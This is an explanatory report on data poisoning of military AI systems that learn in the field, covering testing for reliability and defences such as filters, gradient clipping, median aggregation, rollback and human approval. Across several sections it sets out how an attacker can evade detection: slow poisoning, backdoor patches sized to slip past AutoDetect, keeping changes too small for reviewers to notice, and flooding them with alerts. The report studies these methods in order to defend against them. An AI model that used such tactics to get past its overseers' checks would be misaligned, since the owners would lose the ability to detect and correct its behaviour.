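In February 1942, Germany used gradual jamming to help three large warships, the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen*, return home from Brest through the English Channel. According to the RAF, German signals intelligence began jamming British radar at low power early in the month and slowly increased the intensity to disguise the source. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says the build-up took three days and left the unsuspecting operators unable to tell real targets from noise. The ships came within range of coastal radar at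 about eight in the morning on 12 February and escaped.

A machine that keeps updating its baseline for normal noise could fail in a similar way. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if noise rises by more than 20% from one day to the next, and the enemy raises it by 5% a day. After two weeks the noise has almost doubled without setting off an alarm. A frozen detector that allowed 20% above the original level would raise an alarm on the fourth day. The Germans also needed no access to the British equipment beyond being able to transmit to it, and they knew what day they needed the effect.

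The comparison has an important limit, because the jamming also hid the ships directly. Strong noise can drown out a radar echo whatever the operator has come to expect. *Unternehmen Cerberus* quotes a German navy document of 3 January that called for jamming the enemy "to the greatest extent" while the ships passed through the danger area. The gradual build-up may have delayed suspicion, but heavy jamming would have made the ships hard to detect even if the operators had recognised it at once. A poisoned detector, by contrast, could keep missing ships after the jamming stopped.

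Operators can also reinterpret days of odd interference once someone suggests jamming. At an Air Ministry meeting on 23 February, the chairman opened by describing the jamming as intentional. A simple learning machine has no model of an enemy, and it can't revise what it learned unless someone has kept the data and retrains it.

The escape is also poor evidence of how much the gradual jamming achieved, because the Germans might have got through without the slow build-up. A British submarine and patrol aircraft missed the ships through chance timing and equipment failure, and the next morning's reconnaissance flights met low cloud and poor visibility.

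### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA warns that laboratory attacks on AI don't necessarily show how well the same methods would work in military operations. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to find out by building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

In March 2025, DARPA asked for proposals for tools to assess battlefield AI in ground and air vehicles under operational conditions. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the program's red team would evaluate autonomous systems that were nearly ready for service. The threats include data poisoning, stolen models and physical patterns that fool sensors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic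 warfare* (2025).

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) narrows the programme to AI that classifies or detects things. Language models are excluded, so SABER may reveal little about decision-support tools built on them. The programme counts tampering with the computing environment in which a model runs as a valid attack, so it can examine some of the computer intrusion that the RAND study left out.

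DARPA does not appear to have published any results. When it does, the results may cover evasion and poisoning before release more than online learning. A red team can test how an enemy would manipulate live updates only if one of its test vehicles learns during use and the trial lasts long enough for a gradual attack to work.

### Has it already happened?

No government appears to have publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned one of its learning military systems, although a less prominent report may exist. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but his four examples are civilian. They include Tay and two cases from research, one on manipulating Wikipedia and the LAION image collection and the other on corrupting the medical data behind a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

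His remaining case, the Russian-linked Pravda Network, is the closest to a state attack. The network places manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. AI developers may later collect that content as training data, or a language model may retrieve it while answering a question. An intelligence tool that collects from open sources could take in the same material.

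Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* quotes Jennifer Swanson, who holds that post in the US Army, as saying, "I don't think our data is poisoned now." But she also asked how anyone could know that, particularly when a system keeps learning on the battlefield, and said about a hundred companies had been unable to give her a good answer about how to secure AI development.

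Armed forces that discovered such an attack would probably keep it secret, because admitting it would tell the enemy that the method had worked. The attacker would also have reason to keep quiet, since boasting would prompt the victim to repair the system. The delay between poisoning the data and the resulting harm makes an attack harder to discover. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* contrasts poisoned data with older kinds of sabotage, such as contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, where the harm follows soon after.

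The victim may also mistake an attack for natural drift. If a road sensor starts missing military lorries in December, the cause could be snow, a new type of lorry, or an enemy who has spent weeks driving misleading traffic past it. In each case, engineers would find that the model's weights had changed in response to real vehicles. To prove an attack, they would need a record of what the sensor had learned from and evidence of intent, such as a captured plan or an intercepted order.

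Enemies may also have had few chances to try, because the weapons most clearly designed to learn in the field are experimental. The lack of confirmed cases would be more reassuring if many armed forces had used systems that learn in the field for years and published their failures.

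## What does field learning do to a weapon's reliability?

Field learning makes a weapon's reliability harder to know, even when it makes the weapon better. Testers measure how often one version of a weapon works under stated conditions, and a weapon that updates itself soon becomes a different version. An enemy who influences the updates can choose when the weapon fails, which ordinary test statistics don't account for. If many weapons share what they learn, the enemy may be able to make them all fail at once.

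### How testers show reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated period. To estimate it, testers fix the weapon's configuration (its hardware, software and settings) and run trials under conditions that resemble the stated ones. They then calculate which failure rates are compatible with the results.

Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon works at least 99% of the time, and will reject it after a single failure. If the true reliability were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n. Testers choose the smallest n that makes this chance 10% or less. Since ln 0.10 / ln 0.99 = 229.1, they need 230 trials. If the weapon passes, engineers say it has shown 99% reliability at 90% confidence. The 90% means that the test would pass a weapon with less than 99% reliability at most one time in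 ten.

| Reliability to be shown at 90% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. Allowing one failure in the 99% test raises the number of trials from 230 to 388. These figures assume that every trial tests the same weapon, that no trial's result affects another's, and that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the weapon will meet.

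The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes a traditional test procedure built around a finished design. Engineers check that a system meets its technical specification, and then representative users operate it in conditions close to combat. A system that fails goes back to the engineers. Testing and development end once the system can perform all its intended missions. According to the study, this procedure worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI.

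### Reusing old evidence

If a weapon passes its 230 trials, enters service and updates itself after its first mission, then strictly speaking the trials tested a model that no longer exists. Repeating them after each of 100 missions would take 23,000 trials. To avoid this, the owners have to assume something about how updates change the weapon.

The basic update rule does not guarantee that 99% remains a minimum, though they might assume that updates never reduce performance. That assumption is reasonable when engineers fix a known fault and check the repair. With a high learning rate, however, a single lorry made the road sensor much worse at recognising armoured vehicles. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) expects models to improve overall as they take in more operational data, but warns that corrupted or poisoned data could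 greatly reduce performance, particularly if nobody detects the attack.

A safer assumption is that the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases in which the two versions differ

If the old version fails at most 1% of the time and the new version differs from it in at most 0.1% of cases, the new version fails at most 1.1% of the time. Testers can measure the difference by running both versions on the same recordings, without knowing the right answers. If the versions agree on all 2,302 recordings, testers can be 90% confident that they differ in less than 0.1% of cases. Confidence in the combined result is only 80%, because either the comparison or the earlier test of the old version could be wrong, but the comparison runs on a computer and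 requires no live firing.

Comparing an updated weapon with an earlier version works best when the weapon has learned very little. A sensor that has adapted to snow should give different answers from its summer version, and the comparison can't show whether the new answers are better. Small differences also add up. After 50 updates, each differing from the one before by up to 0.1%, the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 6%. Testers can avoid this build-up by comparing each new version with the one they originally tested.

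They could also test the learning process as a whole. In each trial, they would let a fresh copy of the weapon learn from realistic data for 30 days and then test it once. Running 230 trials would take almost 19 years with a single weapon, but only a month with 230 weapons learning separately. Firing 230 shots from one weapon after a month of learning would be much cheaper, but it would measure just one outcome of the learning process. Simulation could cut the cost if its data were realistic enough. Even then, the result would apply only if wartime data resembled the trial data, and the enemy supplies part of the wartime data.

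### Failures an enemy chooses

A failure rate is a good guide to a weapon's reliability when failures occur by chance. Dust, for example, is no more likely to jam a weapon on an important day than on any other. But an enemy who has taught a weapon a fault can wait until he is ready, then send his forces past the weapon.

Suppose a column of ten armoured vehicles passes a road sensor that misses 1% of vehicles on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the enemy has trained it to miss that type of vehicle, it will miss all ten. In both cases, the sensor could detect 99% of vehicles over a year of traffic.

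Random trials are also a poor way to find a fault of this kind. The table assumes a sensor that always fails on one type of vehicle and never on anything else.

| Share of trials that include the vehicle | Chance that the sensor passes 230 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 79% |
| None | 100% |

A backdoor triggered by a mark on the bonnet belongs in the bottom row, where more trials of the same sort wouldn't help. Testers can improve their chances by testing each situation separately. With 20 types of vehicle and three kinds of weather, showing 99% reliability in every combination would take 13,800 trials, and these still couldn't include every mark an enemy might paint.

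Frequent updates give the enemy more chances to get a bad version through. A version just below 99% reliability has about a 10% chance of passing the 230 trials. If the enemy could cause one such version every week, there would be a better than even chance that at least one passed within seven weeks. The trials are much better at catching crude damage. If the enemy reduced reliability to 95% across all conditions, the weapon would pass about once in 130,000 attempts.

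Engineers can sometimes prove a limit that holds whatever the enemy does, instead of estimating a failure rate. For example, the limit on how far he can shift the simple anomaly detector applies even if attacks do not occur at random. But it depends on his share of the data, and intelligence officers are better placed than testers to judge how large that share could become. Such proofs also exist only for fairly simple models.

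### One hundred weapons, one update

Suppose an army has 100 weapons, each with a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about five will fail, and there is only about a 1% chance that more than ten will. If all 100 instead receive the same updates, and there is a 5% chance that the latest update makes them fail, then usually none will fail, but occasionally all of them will.

| | Independent failures | Shared bad update |
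|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none fail | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 fail | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 5% |

A commander can plan for independent failures by sending a few extra weapons. If he sends 110, he can expect 104 or 105 to work. Extra weapons don't help against a shared bad update, because they carry it too. An air defence force can repair five failed launchers, but if all 100 fail during a raid, it has no air defence. An enemy who caused the fault would also know when to launch the raid.

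A large fleet can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 100 weapons complete their missions after an update, those successes are evidence about only one update. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates are bad, the army would need 230 good updates in a row. At one update a week, that would take more than four years, and an enemy could still start an attack afterwards.

Weapons with frozen models can fail together too. A hundred copies of a model trained only in summer may all miss the same lorry in the snow. But that fault was present during testing, and testers could have found it in any copy. Fleet learning allows a common fault to appear after the tests. Letting each weapon learn alone reduces this danger but gives the testers 100 different models to check. It also may not make failures fully independent, since an enemy could show the same decoys to every weapon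 along a front.

### Which failures matter

A single reliability figure can hide a change in the kind of mistake a weapon makes. Suppose a weapon's software classifies 1,000 vehicles. Before an update, it misses nine enemy vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle for a military one. Afterwards, it misses one enemy vehicle and mistakes nine civilian vehicles for military ones. It is right 99% of the time in both cases, but the update puts eight more civilian vehicles at risk.

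An enemy who wants to get past a weapon would most naturally try to make it miss targets, but another weapon or a soldier may still stop him. An attack on civilians or friendly forces can't be undone, so an army will probably demand a lower rate of such errors than of missed targets. If it demanded 99.9% reliability in leaving civilian vehicles alone, testers would need 2,302 trials with such vehicles after every update that mattered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list friendly fire among the dangers of poorly tested military AI. Poisoning could cause friendly fire without false labels. If an enemy drove captured vehicles into battle, a weapon could learn to associate that type with the enemy while its owners were still using it.

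A weapon can also fail by not acting. *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, explains that traditional safety engineering stops a system when conditions go beyond those its engineers have validated. In war, stopping may itself be a mission failure. An enemy could stage events strange enough to make a weapon designed this way stop. If testers counted each stop as a safe outcome, the weapon's score would stay high even if it stopped too often to be useful.

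Finally, a weapon can lose skills without any attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for one narrow setting can reduce performance elsewhere, even in places the original training covered. A weapon that has spent six months adapting to a desert might therefore do worse in a forest than it did when new. LoRA showed the same kind of loss in Skylark's simulated tests. The usual check is regression testing, which repeats old tests to make sure a change hasn't broken anything. The National Academies say models retrained under operational conditions require it. It can catch ordinary forgetting if the owners have kept tests for the skills the weapon isn't currently using.

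### Operators' trust

Operators learn from experience when to rely on a machine. If an update changes which mistakes the machine makes, that experience can mislead them, even if the machine now makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose the road sensor makes ten errors in every 1,000 vehicles, all on vehicles towing trailers. The operator has noticed this, checks every trailer on the camera, and catches all ten. An update then halves the errors to five but spreads them over other kinds of vehicle. The operator still checks only trailers and misses all five. The update has made the model more accurate, but the operator and sensor together now make five errors instead of none.

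Even telling the operator that the model has changed might not help much, because it is hard to tell from a neural network's weights which vehicles it will now get wrong. If he no longer knows the sensor's weak points, he could check everything, which defeats the purpose of the sensor, or check nothing. If each sensor learns alone, he faces the same problem whenever he moves to another post. After a few unexpected errors, he may switch the sensor off.

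The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. These results can also become outdated as the weapon learns, because a crew's ability to predict it in March is little evidence that they can predict the version they will be using in June.

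### Guidance on systems that change

Official guidance now accepts that testing can't end when a system enters service. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts this most bluntly, saying that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" because users will want continuous retraining. It concludes that an evaluation must also apply to conditions and model versions that weren't tested. Testers will need a wider range of evidence to support such a claim, which will probably cost more and take longer. The guidebook also advises programmes to keep test teams and equipment they might otherwise have given up after release, so that they can detect drift and retest changed models.

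The guidebook describes the problem well but gives no formula for how much a trial of one version reveals about the next version. A Pentagon testing official raised the same issue when he asked the National Academies how much testing is enough for a system that learns.

The National Academies say that before the Air Force fields a substantive update to a system on which safety or a mission depends, it should test the update under realistic operational conditions, possibly in simulation. They expect later versions to need less testing, depending on how much has changed. Such testing is feasible for periodic retraining. One company that worked on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, although its tools measure only the accuracy of the model alone, not the performance of the whole system. A sensor that updates after every vehicle couldn't wait hours for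 each test. If the Air Force applied the rule strictly, such a sensor couldn't make any substantive update until that update had passed a test.

The Pentagon's manual comes closer to covering live learning. Test plans must state when, how and how often a model trains, including whether it trains during the test. Programme managers must set criteria for retesting after release, and survivability tests must include data poisoning. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning because test procedures for it are not yet mature. This would probably leave out learning jammers, the clearest military example of field learning.

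More guidance is on the way. In their June presentation *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited people to take part in a second version of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook came out in September.

The white paper by Sofia and colleagues is more recent and more concerned with method. They argue that armies buy hardware to last decades but need to change software within days or hours. Every update or retraining run can change how a system behaves, so each needs fresh evidence. To make this practical, they propose incremental certification, in which engineers divide the case for a system's safety into separate arguments and re-examine only those that a change affects. This is harder to do inside a neural network than in software made of distinct modules,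 because the same weights serve many purposes. Engineers might have to treat the whole model as one module and retest all of it.

Sofia and colleagues also recommend search-based testing, which is better suited than random trials to testing against an enemy who chooses when to attack. Software repeatedly varies a simulated scenario to find combinations of conditions that make the system fail. Their institute's tool, OpenSBT, has done this for automatic emergency braking in cars. They suggest using it to test against jamming and false sensor signals, but haven't yet validated it under those conditions. A search can find a fault that 230 random trials would miss, though finding nothing doesn't prove that no fault exists. To cover poisoning, the software would also have to search through sequences of training data, a much larger task than searching for one deceptive scene.

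The white paper, which is partly a proposal for work that fortiss would like to do, rates most of its methods as validated only in civilian settings. These include learning on small onboard chips, which researchers have tested under benign conditions but not against hostile sensor inputs. The paper also warns that a safety case based on tests in the best conditions won't hold once an adversary is present.

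### Fewer people to check

Continuous testing needs more testers, but the Pentagon has cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing and wrote the 2024 manual. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery.

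Authorised civilian posts at the office fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The workload therefore rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The counts come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and appear in an August letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

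GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. The armed services run the operational tests, so the cuts mainly weaken the independent check on those tests. GAO did not report any learning weapon escaping scrutiny as a result.

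New technology may be especially likely to miss that check. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Some of its staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). These included the unclassified annual reports on whether major weapons worked, from which outsiders might have learned that a weapon's performance had changed after its release.

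## Can the learning process be protected?

Owners can make a learning system much harder to manipulate, but no known defence reliably stops an attacker who supplies a steady share of the data and knows how the defence works. Systems learn in the field so that they can adapt to real changes, and most defences slow that adaptation. The strongest defences depend on something the enemy can't influence, such as examples the owners collected and checked themselves.

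### Checking where data comes from

A road sensor can attach a digital signature to each recording. The server can then confirm that the recording came from that sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. Signing takes almost no time and makes it much harder to tamper with data in transit. It doesn't protect against staged events, because the sensor signs recordings of the enemy's lorries too. An enemy who captures a sensor may also get its signing key.

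The NCSC advises owners to ask whether their data comes from trusted users or whether anyone can provide it. Anyone can provide data to a sensor on a public road. The owners could still let the sensor learn from a vehicle only after a patrol or a different kind of sensor has independently identified it, but the sensor would then learn only as fast as these confirmations arrived. An enemy who knew the rule would have to fool both sources or use real civilian lorries, which both sources would correctly confirm.

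### Filtering unusual data

A filter discards suspicious examples before the system learns from them. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) shows when four standard defences protect a simple classifier that learns from one example at a time. The attacker in the study knew the data, the model and the defence, and tried to move the model to a chosen target.

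| Defence | What it lets through | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Examples whose measurements are not too large overall | Slows it but never stops it |
| Trusted labeller | Examples within the size limit, correctly labelled | Blocks some targets but not others |
| Distance limit | Examples near the average for their class | Blocks some targets if strict |
| "Slab" filter | Examples near their class average, measured only along the line between the two class averages | Blocks some targets if strict, and usually discards less honest data |

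The size limit is weak because the attacker can send many small examples that all push the model the same way. Each time he gets ten times closer to his target, it takes only the same fixed number of extra examples. Using a trusted labeller fails if correctly labelled examples can push the model towards the target, as the hot-engined lorries did.

The slab filter might have stopped those lorries. Suppose the average civilian vehicle has heat 1 and glass 1, and the average military vehicle has heat 3 and no glass. Measured along the line between these averages, a civilian lorry with heat 2 and glass 1 is 40% of the way to the military average. A filter that accepts civilian vehicles only up to 30% of the way would discard it, but it would also discard every ordinary lorry with a hot engine, so the sensor would keep mistaking them for military vehicles.

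Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The slab filter did best, and could resist the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the honest examples. When the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, filters that discarded 10% or 30% of the stream usually gave the lowest errors. Stricter filters slowed learning too much. In the extreme case, a filter rejects all the honest data and the model learns only from the attacker.

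The damage an attacker could do also depended on the difficulty of the task. In one theoretical case, every honest example contained all the information the model needed, and an attacker who added 10% more data could cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. In another, each honest example gave the model information about only one of 10,000 features, and the same attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. The road sensor has a similar problem with a rare type of vehicle, because honest traffic includes few examples of it.

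These results cover simple classifiers, not neural networks or backdoors. The distance and slab filters also need clean data to set their limits, and that data goes out of date when conditions change. If a filter updates its own limits instead, the enemy can shift them, as with the simple anomaly detector.

### Learning from untrusted web traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. *WAPP* (2026) describes one that learns what legitimate entries look like in each field of a form and blocks anything else. Its developers, at the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, first trained it on about 990 honest entries for a username field, with no protection against poisoning. When about two poisoned entries (0.2%) were included, it accepted 17% of later attacks on average. At 0.5% it accepted half of them, and at 1% all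 of them. This version didn't require a character to be common before allowing it, so honest entries without the character did little to offset a poisoned entry that contained it.

The protected version learns about a field only after at least 50 network addresses have used it over at least 12 hours. It also allows a special character, such as a quotation mark, only if that character appears in at least 90% of entries. In a separate test where about a tenth of the records were poisoned, the full set of filters cut the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%, with the 90% rule contributing most. An older method let through 29%.

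The developers then tested the rules against an attacker who knew some of them. He spread his requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours, but he could get his chosen character into at most half of the entries, so the 90% rule kept it out.

This protection made the firewall hard to use. It blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one test and every legitimate comment in another. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% ended the false alarms on a sample of 43 usernames, and the firewall still blocked all 13 real attacks in that test. But the attacker who reached 50% would easily pass a 10% threshold, so the more usable setting would probably let him back in. A jammer that has to respond during one flight also couldn't wait 12 hours.

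### Finding poisoned military images

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines poisoned pictures of military vehicles. The researchers assembled 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military lorries and tanks. The attacker in their study pasted a small coloured square, called a patch, into some of the training pictures and labelled the vehicles in them as military lorries. The aim was to make the model later classify any vehicle pictured with the patch as a military lorry.

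The attack worked well only when a large share of the pictures was poisoned. With 20% poisoned, it worked at most 10% of the time. With 40%, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94% to about 72%, which its owners would probably notice. In many cases, the model misclassified clean pictures as often as patched ones, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors than the patch did.

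AutoDetect looks for the patches with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patches badly. AutoDetect finds the worst-reconstructed area of each picture and flags the picture if the error there is unusually large compared with clean examples. Given one poisoned and one clean military picture, it gave the poisoned one the higher score 94% of the time. It did slightly better on two general image collections. It needed only 99 clean military pictures for comparison, few enough for a person to check.

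An attacker who knows about AutoDetect can use a smaller patch. At its normal setting, the software did no better than guessing on patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, but in their tests with 30% of the data poisoned, the most successful attack on the newer of two models used a 10-pixel patch.

In these tests, half the pictures were poisoned. Suppose instead that only 100 out of 10,000 pictures are poisoned, and that the software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Someone would still have to check those 590 pictures, though that is much less work than checking all 10,000.

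The study assumes that an enemy can secretly alter a training set, perhaps because it came from open sources, and can later attach a real patch to a tank or building. It treats tampering with images inside a military system as improbable because of strict cyber security. These assumptions are reasonable for a model trained on public pictures, though a state that can break into military networks might do more. They don't cover staged events, such as one using thirteen ordinary lorries, where there would be no patch for AutoDetect to find. The study used only digital patches, so it is unclear how well the software would detect painted ones.

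### Limiting the size of each update

If an example gets through the filters, the owners can still limit how far it moves the model. In gradient clipping, the software shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length but leaves its direction unchanged. With a learning rate of 1, one hot-engined lorry cut the road sensor's probability for an armoured vehicle from 95% to 20%. If the software had clipped the gradient to a length of 0.5, the probability would have fallen only to 84%.

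In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) tested a standard algorithm whose steps can grow exponentially, which lets it reach a distant answer quickly. When they reversed 20 of its 400 gradients, its parameter moved far from the correct value. Their defence combines clipping with a penalty on large parameters.

Clipping also slows legitimate learning by the same amount, so the sensor takes longer to adapt to snow. The enemy can respond by sending more vehicles. In the clipped example, three lorries in a row bring the probability for the armoured vehicle down to 26%. To limit the total damage, the owners also need to limit how far the model can move from the version they tested. That limit holds however long the enemy keeps trying, but it also prevents the sensor from adapting to large, real changes in the road.

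### Combining updates from a fleet

To stop one captured unit from skewing the whole fleet's model, the server can take the median of the updates for each parameter instead of the average. The median is the middle value in sorted order, so an extreme value affects it no more than any other value on the same side of the middle.

Suppose 180 honest sensors send updates that follow a bell curve, and 20 captured ones all send enormous values in the same direction. The enemy can shift the average as far as he likes, but the median by only about a seventh of the honest updates' standard deviation. He can repeat this small shift every round, though, and the model will drift unless the honest updates correct it. An enemy who controls more than half the sensors can set the median to any value.

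Taking the median also discards updates from uncompromised sensors that have seen something unusual. If a new armoured vehicle appears on three roads out of 200, three sensors may learn to recognise it, but the median will follow the other 197. The fleet is therefore slowest to learn about new threats, which it most needs to recognise. An enemy can also shift the median without capturing any sensors, by driving the same misleading lorries past most of them so that their genuine updates are skewed in the same direction.

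### Testing each new version

Before an update takes effect, the owners can run the new version on protected examples, which are recordings with known answers that the enemy had no part in and the system never learns from. A computer can fairly quickly test a small model on the 230 recordings needed to show 99% reliability, but collecting recordings of a new vehicle or season can take weeks. If the owners have only summer recordings, they may reject a sensor that has adapted well to snow.

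Testing on newly collected data can't solve this, because the enemy may have poisoned that data too. Test examples protected from the enemy must also resemble real use. In the *WAPP* tests, firewall rules with high evidence scores blocked none of 108 artificial legitimate entries, but a username rule with an equally high score then blocked 28 of 43 usernames that were more realistic.

An attacker who knows what the test covers will avoid changing the behaviour it checks. He might teach the sensor to miss only vehicles with a certain mark on the bonnet. If the protected recordings are stored on the sensor, he could learn what the test covers by capturing a sensor.

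The NCSC suggests running an updated model in parallel with the old one, or giving it to a small group of users first. A road sensor could run the new version in the background for a week and report to the operator every vehicle on which the two versions differ. This gives people a much shorter list to check, but delays each update by a week. The NCSC's earlier edition says that local updates may need less testing if they affect only one copy of a model, which makes sense because a bad update does less harm on one sensor than on two hundred.

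### Rolling back

If a bad update gets through, the owners can return to an earlier version. The NCSC advises them to track the data and updates so that they can trace the source of an attack and undo it. Keeping earlier versions takes storage but doesn't slow learning in normal use. Rolling back, however, removes everything the system has learned since the earlier version, including what was correct.

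A slow attack makes it hard to choose which earlier version of the model to restore. If the enemy began in March and the owners notice in June, the owners have to go back to February's version and lose everything the system has learned since. If they kept the recordings it learned from, they can retrain without the suspicious ones, provided they can identify them. An enemy might also stage events so strange that the system repeatedly rolls back its own learning. The system would then have the disadvantages of a frozen model without having been tested as one.

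### Occasional and constant attacks

A June 2026 paper, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, shows how much depends on the number of attacks. Its learner receives a series of tasks, each with its own data. For each one, it chooses the model that minimises:

error on the new task + penalty for moving away from the previous model

The owner sets the penalty. The attacker's budget limits the average squared size of his changes to a task's data. An attack is infrequent if he poisons a fixed number of tasks, however many there are in total, and frequent if he poisons a steady share of them, such as one in ten. Hu and Duan ask whether the learner's error still falls towards the best possible level as the number of tasks grows.

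| Tasks poisoned | Budget for each attack | Changes push in a consistent direction | Can a defence guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady share | Limited | Yes | No |
| Steady share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| Fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with a check on updates |
| Steady share | Limited | No | Yes, with an adjusted penalty |

The first row is the most worrying because it describes a patient enemy who keeps pushing the learner in the same direction. If he does this often enough, his changes look statistically the same as a real change in the data. A penalty strong enough to keep them out would also stop the learner from adapting. The proof shows only that no penalty works in every case, so a defence might still succeed in a particular one. It also covers only learners that use this type of penalty. An owner who can check the truth independently, for example by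 sending a patrol, is in a better position.

For occasional attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check on the two most recent updates. A sudden large change in the model could come from a new attack or from a legitimate task correcting the effects of an old one, so they calculate a score that removes the influence of everything before the last two tasks. If the score is far above its recent average, the system restores the model from before both updates.

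In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 image-recognition tasks. The check found all ten attacks, and the model ended up about as accurate as an unattacked one. On one of the two datasets, accuracy alone gave little sign of the attacks. With each alarm, the model loses what it learned from two tasks, so ten attacks can erase up to twenty tasks' worth of learning. If the attacker poisons nearly every task, the check discards almost all of what the model learns.

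The mathematical guarantee assumes a simple linear model, an attacker who alters only labels, and tasks that share the same true answer. Its limit on the error grows with the square of the number of attacks, so twice as many attacks require four times as many tasks to reach the same limit. The practical version compares each score with recent ones, and an enemy might get past it by strengthening attacks very gradually, as the Germans did with their jamming before the Channel Dash.

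Hu and Duan also tested a method that stores old examples. It resisted occasional attacks better than an ordinary penalty did, because the clean stored examples limited how far attacks could shift the model. It did much worse under frequent attacks. Storing examples is therefore a less general defence than the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues might suggest.

### Human approval

People can approve or reject an update before it takes effect. The NCSC suggests an automatic alert when a model differs significantly from its original or previous version, so that someone can check it. The comparison with the original matters most, because a slow attack may change the model very little from one version to the next.

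Having people approve each update is slow. If 200 sensors each produce one update a day and each update takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers also can't tell much from a list of changed weights, and if they look at the recordings they will see real lorries with correct labels. Their main advantage is that they can use information the sensor doesn't have. For example, an intelligence officer who has heard that the enemy is hiring lorries may wonder why so many have driven past this week.

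An enemy who knows about the reviewers can keep each change too small to attract attention. The enemy can also cause so many alerts that the reviewers start approving updates without looking. The NCSC says that how often people should test updates depends on the application and how much risk its owners will accept.

### What "no-regret" guarantees leave out

A "no-regret" algorithm comes with a guarantee that sounds like protection against an enemy, because it can hold even when an opponent chooses the data. The guarantee limits a quantity called regret:

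regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight

Regret divided by the number of rounds falls towards zero. But regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the usual guarantee measures both losses on the data the learner received, which the enemy may have falsified.

The deceived jammer could therefore meet the guarantee and still do badly. Suppose it uses technique B in all 1,000 attempts. Its records show about 300 successes and suggest that technique A would have had only 200, so it has no regret. In reality, A would have disrupted the radar 800 times, so the jammer has missed 500 successes.

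Some researchers measure regret on the true data instead. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) gives a guarantee that weakens gradually as total falsification grows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an attacker who sees the learner's choice before falsifying the result, as an enemy radar operator could.

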